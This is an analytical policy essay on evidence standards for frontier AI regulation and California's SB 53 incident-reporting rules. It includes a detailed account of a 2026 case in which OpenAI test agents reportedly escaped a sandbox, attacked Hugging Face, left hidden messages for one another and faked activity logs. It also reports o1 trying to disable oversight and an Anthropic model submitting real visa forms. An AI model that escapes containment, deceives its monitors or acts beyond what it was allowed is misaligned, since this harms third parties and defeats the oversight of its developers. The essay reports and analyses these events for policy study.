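On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state develop rules based on a scientific analysis of where frontier models were heading. He also signed a law requiring California's emergency office to study AI threats to infrastructure, including ones that could cause mass casualties, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). The state would therefore look for evidence, but frontier developers had no new duty to test their models and supply it.

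### The case for demanding strong evidence

Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors made the best-known academic case for a high standard in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Casper and colleagues quote its central claim, that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. That condition matters because a licensing agency is hard to undo once companies have reorganised around it, whereas a duty to register a model is not. Bommasani's group also called for registration, testing, red-teaming and incident reporting, but did not say what regulators should do about them.

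If a law makes developers spend their safety budgets on one imagined danger, they will have less to spend on others. It may also be better to intervene elsewhere. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted to control the physical tools needed for biological and chemical weapons. Such controls would work whether a terrorist got instructions from a chatbot or a textbook.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If a fraudster can write a convincing email in ten minutes without AI, a law that stopped chatbots from writing such emails might do little to protect victims, and fraud is illegal anyway. Asking about marginal risk is a good way to avoid regulating AI for dangers that come mostly from other sources.

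But the answer depends heavily on what AI is compared with. If each new model raised amateur hackers' success rate by a fifth over the last, five successive models would raise it to about two and a half times its original level, though no single increase would look alarming. Casado compared AI with "existing computer systems", a category that includes more AI every year. A fixed baseline, such as an amateur with only a search engine, avoids this problem.

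Evidence of marginal risk is also a poor condition for requiring tests, because researchers usually have to test a model to learn how much risk it adds. A regulator who needed that evidence first would be in the EPA's old position with untested chemicals. Marginal risk is much more useful as something for the tests to measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally that nobody can test estimates of the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial general intelligence. We can test a weather forecaster's 70% predictions by counting how often it rained on a hundred days with that forecast. If one expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%, we have no similar track record for deciding which of them to believe, and a policy based on the higher number may reflect little more than that expert's temperament. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue against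 the precautionary principle and want policymakers to avoid commitments based on speculative estimates.

This is as good a reason to distrust confident claims that the risk is negligible as it is to distrust precise forecasts of doom. Many narrower questions can still be tested by measurement, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of network. Narayanan was one of Bommasani's co-authors, so he evidently saw no conflict between doubting the forecasts and collecting more data.

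Critics of regulation disagree about which harms meet the evidentiary standard. Lofgren considered the evidence of AI discrimination ample, while Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, called action on discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". Demanding evidence does little to resolve such disagreements until someone specifies how much evidence is needed and what kind.

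### Why the available evidence may be biased

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that policymakers who rely on existing evidence will systematically neglect some risks, because that evidence depends on who produces it and what is easy to study.

Companies know the most about their own models and choose what to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which resulted from Newsom's request, cites a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. Companies can also have legal reasons to know less. Casper and colleagues quote advice from a legal website that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. Chemical companies faced a similar incentive under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which required them to report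 known dangers but not to look for them.

Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly count how often a model insults an ethnic group, but a slight preference for some applicants' names over others is harder to detect. Standard tests can mislead too. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability.

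Harms without precedent leave no record. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine successes exclude only failure rates above about 28%, so they were very weak evidence of safety. Engineers' specific warnings about the design were better evidence, but managers discounted them.

Industry money is the most contentious source of bias. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also point out that the original Bommasani article did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. The complaint about disclosure was fair, but the affiliations do not show that the article's argument was wrong. A later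 version, published in *Science* in July 2025, lists its authors' company ties.

Biases can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. A developer may benefit when people think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, and donors who worry about catastrophe fund some safety research. Bias is a good reason to want independent data, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

Casper and colleagues show how familiar the demand for more evidence sounds by printing three unlabelled quotations and asking readers to match them to the debates over tobacco, climate change and AI. The likeness is striking but proves little, because someone resisting a false alarm would use much the same words as someone resisting a true one.

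### Fifteen ways to collect evidence

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that missing evidence has different implications for substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. A lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, because the ban might be a mistake, but it strengthens the case for a label, which tells people what they are eating.

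They propose 15 objectives, none of which requires a government to decide in advance which AI risks are real:

- a government institute to study AI, and a register of frontier models;
- documents from developers on each model's intended behaviour, risks, safeguards, security, computing use and shutdown procedures;
- risk assessments by the developer and by an independent party, and monitoring after release;
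- publication of these documents in redacted form, with full copies for regulators, and a power for courts to compare one developer's documents with another's;
- labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting.

The table counts how many of the 15 each government had adopted, using Casper and colleagues' ratings from February 2025. It is now out of date. For the United States, it covers only federal policy, and it predates SB 53, California's law on frontier models.

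| | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Proposed, in full or part | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Only the EU had adopted incident reporting for frontier developers, and no government fully required independent risk assessments. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each received their one full mark for having a government AI institute, which could study models but did not by itself require companies to do anything. Each objective also counts equally, although registering models is a much smaller step than independently assessing each one.

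### Is process regulation cheap?

Casper and colleagues argue that these duties cost far less than substantive rules, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome ones. This is probably right for large developers. If testing, paperwork and an audit together cost $2 million (an invented figure), that would be at most 2% of the training cost of any model that SB 1047 covered. The driverless-car industry spends about $2 million a year on all its federal crash reports.

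Delay may hurt a developer more than the work itself if a rival releases a newer model in the meantime. Registration and incident reports cause little or no delay, but an independent assessment required before release could cause a lot if there are few qualified assessors. Commenters on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* complained that outside evaluation was immature and lacked standards.

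A process rule can also act as a ban. If the law requires developers to monitor how people use their models, a company can comply by examining the conversations on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because other people run the copies. A strict monitoring duty would therefore stop that developer from publishing the model, even though the rule does not directly restrict releases. SB 1047's shutdown duty raised a similar worry, although it applied only to models that a developer directly controlled. Lofgren thought entrepreneurs would still avoid building products on a model that its developer could switch off.

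Some of the cost is intentional. Casper and colleagues want developers to create documents that courts and the public can examine, because a company that has written down a danger will find it harder to ignore. These documents may take little staff time to produce, but they could lead to expensive lawsuits, which makes the proposals more burdensome than the staff time alone suggests. That burden is meant to fall more heavily on careless companies than on those that already handle risks well.

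### Do reporting rules lead to heavier ones?

Companies might also fear that evidence collected under a mild law will later justify a strict one. Casper and colleagues accept that regulation and liability can expand in this way, but reply that a legislature that tightens the rules after reading the reports is acting on evidence, as advocates of evidence-based policy want.

That answer depends on legislators reading the evidence well. A few frightening incidents can attract more attention than thousands of uneventful uses, and an agency with staff and a budget has its own reasons to expand. Ambiguous reports could then lead to unnecessary restrictions.

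In older industries, however, collecting data has not reliably led to strict rules. NHTSA has mostly relaxed its crash-reporting order since 2021. The EPA obtained tests of many chemicals under the original TSCA but restricted very few. Congress toughened drug law in 1962 because of thalidomide, not because an earlier reporting duty had gradually expanded. A major disaster seems more likely than routine reports to lead to severe regulation, so developers who dislike severe rules have some reason to want early warnings.

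### A broader definition of evidence

In June 2025 the group that Newsom had asked for advice published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The group's three leaders and two lead writers, one of them Bommasani, also co-wrote the *Science* article that followed in July. The report took no position on any particular bill, but it defined evidence much more broadly than Lofgren had. Evidence could include theoretical predictions, computer models, simulations, attempts to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as observed harms. The report argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

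By this definition, evidence can exist even if there have been no past disasters. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 tried to disable the supposed oversight in 5% of tests in which it was pursuing a goal and had information that it would be shut down and was being watched. These results are evidence of how such models can behave, even though no one was harmed.

The nuclear comparison makes the broader definition look safer than it is. Physicists could predict an explosion because they had a well-tested theory and could calculate the energy released. Researchers have no comparable theory of how a language model behaves in new situations. An artificial test shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use or how much damage it would do. If simulations are to count as evidence, regulators need a way to tell good simulations from bad. The group recommended independent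 checks of companies' claims, which would help, but it acknowledged that the science of testing AI was still immature.

The evidence had also changed since the veto. By May 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported that their models were approaching or might have reached the companies' own danger thresholds. Lawmakers learned this only because the companies chose to publish it.

### Tobacco and oil

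The group used tobacco to show what happens when an industry controls the evidence. Studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a short warning on each packet that smoking might be hazardous. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies had known, and in a 1998 settlement the four largest agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

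Oil companies studied a danger that was still mostly in the future. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt the ice caps and raise sea levels. The California group credits Exxon's researchers with forecasting global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. In 1980 an engineer from Stanford told an industry task force that warming could halt world economic growth. Six months later the Institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

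The oil example better supports using models and simulations, since the forecasts came before most of the damage. Both examples mainly support disclosure, because the companies had evidence and concealed or disputed it. For some AI risks, the decisive evidence may not exist in anyone's files. In that case, forcing a company to open its records would reveal how little it knows. That might justify more testing, but it would not show that the company's model was dangerous.

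These are also two cases in which the warnings proved right. A fair estimate of how reliable early warnings are would need to include false alarms.

The group said that AI companies might not have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies. Many AI companies have called for transparency and published thresholds at which they would add safeguards. Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison was unfair because AI companies were cooperating far more. They had a point, because a developer that announces its model might help make a weapon is doing nearly the opposite of what cigarette makers did. But voluntary openness could end when it becomes expensive, and the group concluded that only time would show whether companies kept their promises.

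### When safety rules worked

The California group also described industries that prospered under safety rules. Pesticide makers must provide extensive toxicity studies, but regulators can approve a product conditionally or make an exception in an emergency. Building codes specify details as small as the height of a stair, and builders still put up houses. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Seat belts now save more than 8,900 American lives a year, by a federal estimate.

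These examples are good evidence against the claim that safety rules necessarily ruin an industry. They are weaker evidence about how to regulate a harm that has not happened, because engineers could study thousands of car crashes and falls before deciding what to require. Pesticides are a closer parallel to AI because companies must test a new product before anyone has reported an injury, though AI testers often lack toxicologists' knowledge of what to look for. The group also noted that AI crosses borders easily and that people cannot opt out of its effects on society.

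The third main example, the internet, shows the harm acting late can do. Researchers were warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. But by then designers had built insecure conventions into the network, and many of the weaknesses remained. Early rules can become entrenched in the same way, though, which is why Bommasani's group wanted strong evidence before any highly committal rules.

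### What the two sides still disagree about

The researchers on the two sides now agree on much. The *Science* article cites Casper and colleagues' paper and warns that companies have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. It recommends mandatory disclosure of safety practices, monitoring after release and legal protection for independent researchers, which all resemble items on the list of 15. California has also moved in this direction with SB 53, which requires disclosure and incident reports but not the annual audits in SB 1047.

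The two groups differ most over testing before release. Bommasani's group wants governments to "incentivize" it, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require both internal and independent assessments. The California group suggested that developers who test enough and publish a summary could be exempt from some reporting duties. This would reward testing, but regulators would lose some of the reports that reveal what tests miss.

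They also disagree about what should trigger the rules. Casper and colleagues accept thresholds based on cost or computing power for process rules, but the California group would use computing power only as a first filter. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had just shown that a developer could build a powerful model with less computing power. The group preferred thresholds based on test results or on how widely people use a model, though it admitted these are harder to apply. A developer can estimate its computing use before training, but learns the test results only afterwards and the number of users only after release.

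There is still no agreement on how much evidence should justify blocking a model. The *Science* article proposes "if-then" rules, in which policymakers agree beforehand what they will do if a particular finding appears. People who disagree about whether a danger is five or fifty years away could still agree on the response. But such a rule takes effect only if someone looks for the finding, so it works much better with a duty to test than with an incentive that a company can decline.

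## California's reporting law and the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. In July 2026, news broke that AI agents OpenAI was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, and the fourth combines several conditions that a developer could dispute. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many similar events they have not disclosed.

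### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its reporting duty applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for California legislators, lists four kinds of event that these companies must report:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (its internal parameters) without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
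- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

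The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition applies only if the model also does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

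A developer has 15 days after "discovering" an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law, but Cal OES must give legislators an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Members of the public can also submit reports, but Cal OES has to review only those from developers.

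A developer could probably fill in this form in an afternoon once it knew the facts. Federal rules for driverless cars require a comparable report when an air bag deploys.

### What the late amendments removed

The bill was much broader two months before it passed. The same committee's July 2025 analysis describes a draft in which two of the three categories that now require harm either did not require it or counted financial losses.

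| | Draft of July 2025 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or copying | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any deception that subverts controls, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
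| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

Only the last of these changes widened the law. The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing to opponents' concerns and describes one amendment as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Other amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

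The change to the first category is the hardest to defend. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model, the July draft would have required the developer to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. Under the law as passed, the developer need not report the theft under that category until someone is hurt and it has connected the injury to the stolen copy. By then the warning would be of little use, since nobody can retrieve every copy of a stolen file.

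The legislature had good reasons to narrow the July draft somewhat. The draft set no minimum for property damage, so an agent that escaped its developer's control and wasted $10 on an online service might have required a report. "Unauthorised access" could include an employee opening a file without the right permission. But the legislature could have excluded trivial events by setting a minimum loss, or by limiting the unauthorised access category to copying by outsiders. Instead it removed property damage from the loss-of-control category and added a requirement of bodily injury to the unauthorised access category.

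Business groups also thought the deadline was too strict. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objecting that developers might not know all the facts within 15 days. The law deals with this by letting a developer amend its report when it learns more.

### How sure a developer must be

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions, in *§ 1420. Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2026), contain the same four categories as California's law. Illinois's SB 315 also uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, and are clearer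 about when that period begins.

In California, the reporting period begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, but the law's reporting section does not specify how certain the developer must be. A company could argue that it has not discovered an incident until its own investigation shows that the event meets the definition.

New York nearly adopted a rule that would have made this problem worse. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced an agreement to amend it. Under her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours for reporting would have started at a "determination" that an incident had occurred. A developer could have postponed the deadline by delaying that determination.

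In the final text, the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours also begin when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that Illinois uses the same standard and requires the developer to notify the state's attorney general as well.

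The difference between a reasonable belief and a determination could easily amount to weeks. Suppose an agent tampers with its developer's monitoring system and a hospital patient dies the same day. On Monday the developer's engineers find records linking the two events, but an internal review takes four more weeks to confirm the link. The developer might have a reasonable belief on Monday, but it would not make a determination until the review ended.

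However, the lower standard in New York and Illinois changes only how sure a developer must be that an event has occurred. The event must still be as serious as in California. As with the rulings on leaded petrol and benzene, the strength of the evidence and the size of the danger are separate issues. A developer can't reasonably believe that a loss of control has caused bodily injury if nobody appears to be hurt.

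New York originally planned to require much less harm before an incident had to be reported. A State Senate print of the bill covered four kinds of "safety incident", including the theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Nobody had to be hurt, but the incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. National Law Review describes similar wording in the act as Hochul signed it, which the agreed amendments then replaced with California's categories.

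### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing internally how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

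Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents were its own.

OpenAI then gave outside investigators limited access. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the two groups found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring it.

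The investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how effectively the company had responded. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not establish what OpenAI knew in May or why the testing continued. A regulator would need to know both to judge whether the company had been careless.

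Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, and Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a stranger case that Anthropic reported in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them.

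### Applying the definition

The three categories that require harm do not cover the Hugging Face break-in. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but that counts only if someone suffers bodily injury. The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the break-in, because it also counted damage to money or property, and the attack imposed costs on Hugging Face.

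That leaves the category for deception. Arnold and Llerena broke it into three conditions and found each of them uncertain.

The first requirement is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so, or might simply have used every available means to complete the task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs that METR found are much better evidence of deception, because a false log misleads the people who monitor the system.

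But that evidence became public in late August. If OpenAI discovered the incident no later than 21 July, when it announced its role, the 15-day reporting period ended by 5 August. OpenAI already had the logs, but it would have had to search them for signs of deception to find out whether it had a duty to report.

The second condition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure skill at cyberattacks, not willingness to deceive OpenAI, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company. They considered this condition arguably met. OpenAI could reply that agents without safety filters were quite likely to misbehave, but expecting misbehaviour is different from designing a test to elicit it.

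The third condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that the break-in fell far short of mass injury or billion-dollar damage, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions. But the agents did two of the three things listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. Only the scale of the harm fell short of the definition, and the cooperation of 700 agents suggests that a larger attack is possible.

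The phrase is also ambiguous because the law sets no baseline for measuring an increase. Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophic AI cyberattack at 1% before the break-in and 3% afterwards. Their estimate has tripled, but the models were just as dangerous the day before. The break-in may satisfy the condition if it refers to what people have learned, but probably doesn't if it refers to a change in the danger itself.

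A report is much less likely when all three conditions are required than when only one is. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's lawyer sees a 70% chance that the deception condition applies, a 70% chance for the evaluation condition and a 50% chance for the risk condition. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three apply is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25%. A company that reports only when it probably has to would then not report, even though each condition is at least as likely as not to apply.

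Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that developers often can't assess deception or increased risk without the information that an incident report is meant to produce. The EPA had a similar problem with untested chemicals before 2016.

### The state's explanation

A State Assembly committee held a hearing on the break-in on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

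This is a sensible limit. If a criminal tricks someone in an AI company's payroll department into revealing a password, Cal OES has no special reason to hear about it, and hundreds of such reports would waste its time. The FDA's experience with urgent reports from drug trials shows that unnecessary reports can badly obscure important ones. But the Hugging Face break-in differs from ordinary cybercrime because an AI company's own models carried it out. A law could require reports of attacks by a developer's models without requiring reports of every attack on a developer.

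Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The narrow definition makes compliance hard to judge. A developer that files no reports for a year may have had no incidents, may have had several that fell outside the four categories, or may have broken the law by not reporting.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose evidence that the government can check, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules. The report also says California should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In the Hugging Face case, all the public evidence came from Hugging Face,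 OpenAI and the investigators to whom OpenAI gave access, and none came through the reporting duty.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The final text of SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident". The bill defined this as one of four kinds of event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. New York's original list of safety incidents was almost the same.

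The break-in fits two of SB 1047's four kinds of event. The agents acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, and the controls meant to contain them failed. The definition did not require deception or exclude any type of evaluation. OpenAI could still have denied that the break-in demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, much as it could dispute the "materially increased" condition in SB 53.

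Wiener is therefore probably right. Under the bill, the lawyer in the earlier example would have to consider only the risk condition, so the chance of a duty to report would be 50% instead of 25%. The bill would also have started the 72 hours once there was a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. If the irregular activity in May was serious enough to qualify, the state might have received a report weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

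Some of SB 1047's supporters also argue that the bill could have helped prevent the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, says it would have let the state begin setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take extra measures against a loss of control. This claim is much harder to assess, because an annual audit might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment or might have confirmed that the company was following a safety protocol with the same weaknesses.

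Wiener also said the summer's events had proved the bill's critics wrong. The events did show that models could attack another company without being told to, which some critics had dismissed as science fiction. But the bill's main purpose was to prevent mass casualties and enormous financial losses, and the break-in caused neither. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI.

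### OpenAI's request and the audit laws

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for laws that force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed SB 1047 and had supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor their models for behaviour that "could bypass" another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

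This wording clearly covers the Hugging Face break-in, and the word "could" means that it also covers failed attempts. But the proposal covers only threats to other companies' confidential information. If an agent sabotaged OpenAI's own monitoring system, or deleted a hospital's files without reading them, OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply. The rule probably wouldn't cover the visa applications either, because the model used a form open to the public.

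The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and SB 53's reporting rules did not change. Newsom signed two other bills. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, while AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The two laws should make good audits easier to find if California later makes them compulsory, but for now a developer that expects bad results can avoid an audit.

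On 18 September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. He asked them how to require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their safety frameworks, and a way to shut models down in an emergency, which SB 1047 would also have required. The agencies also had to consider extending incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

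### The November recommendations

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report would require developers to report more types of incidents and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The deadline would be 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

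The report also recommends state safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. California would license the auditors, and might choose which one tests each company so that auditors do not depend on the companies for work. A METR employee had told a State Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors, whom the September 2025 amendments to SB 53 left out, and to former employees.

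A shutdown would require much more evidence than an incident report would. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal to let officials halt a model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

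The difference makes sense because shutting down a popular model could cost its developer and users hundreds of millions of dollars, while an incident report might take a few days of staff time. But the "least restrictive" requirement resembles the rule that defeated the EPA's asbestos ban. The EPA had ten years to compare milder options, while an official facing an attack in progress would have a few hours. Much would depend on whether the courts accepted a rough estimate. The state's report acknowledges that shutdown orders would also do little about copies of a model running on outside servers.

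### No special session

None of these recommendations has legal force until the legislature acts. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom announced in late November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days. A special session would have allowed a new law to take effect immediately.

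No special session had followed by early December. The legislature's two-year term ended on 30 November, which killed every pending bill. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), legislative expert Chris Micheli says the new legislature's only planned meeting before January is a ceremonial one of about two hours on 7 December. Members return on 4 January, the day governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office.

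Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting", independent verification and shutdown powers. On 1 December Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills and that he would issue another executive order the following week. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that this order would let state agencies begin the administrative work before the bills pass. The order can't create a new duty for AI companies to report incidents. Companies still decide how, when and what to report after their models break out, as Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November.

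California will have taken more than five months to change a definition, if it does so at all, even with a sympathetic governor, a well-publicised incident and a request from the company responsible. This delay is a reason to give an agency some power to revise reporting rules between legislative sessions, as Arnold and Llerena recommend. An early draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a narrower power to update which developers the law covered, but the legislature removed that provision.

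### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) summarises the complaint's allegations that OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state also alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

A lawsuit can produce evidence that a report under SB 53 would not. The court can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages from May and June, and witnesses may have to testify about what managers knew. But a lawsuit usually begins only after the harm and takes years, and the state will normally have the burden of proof.

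The suit could also discourage other companies from voluntarily disclosing similar incidents. OpenAI revealed its role, let in outside investigators and asked for a stronger law, yet California still sued it. That risk is a strong argument for requiring reports, so that companies are no longer at a disadvantage for being open. It also helps explain why GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends testing "safe harbor" protection for companies that report early and candidly.

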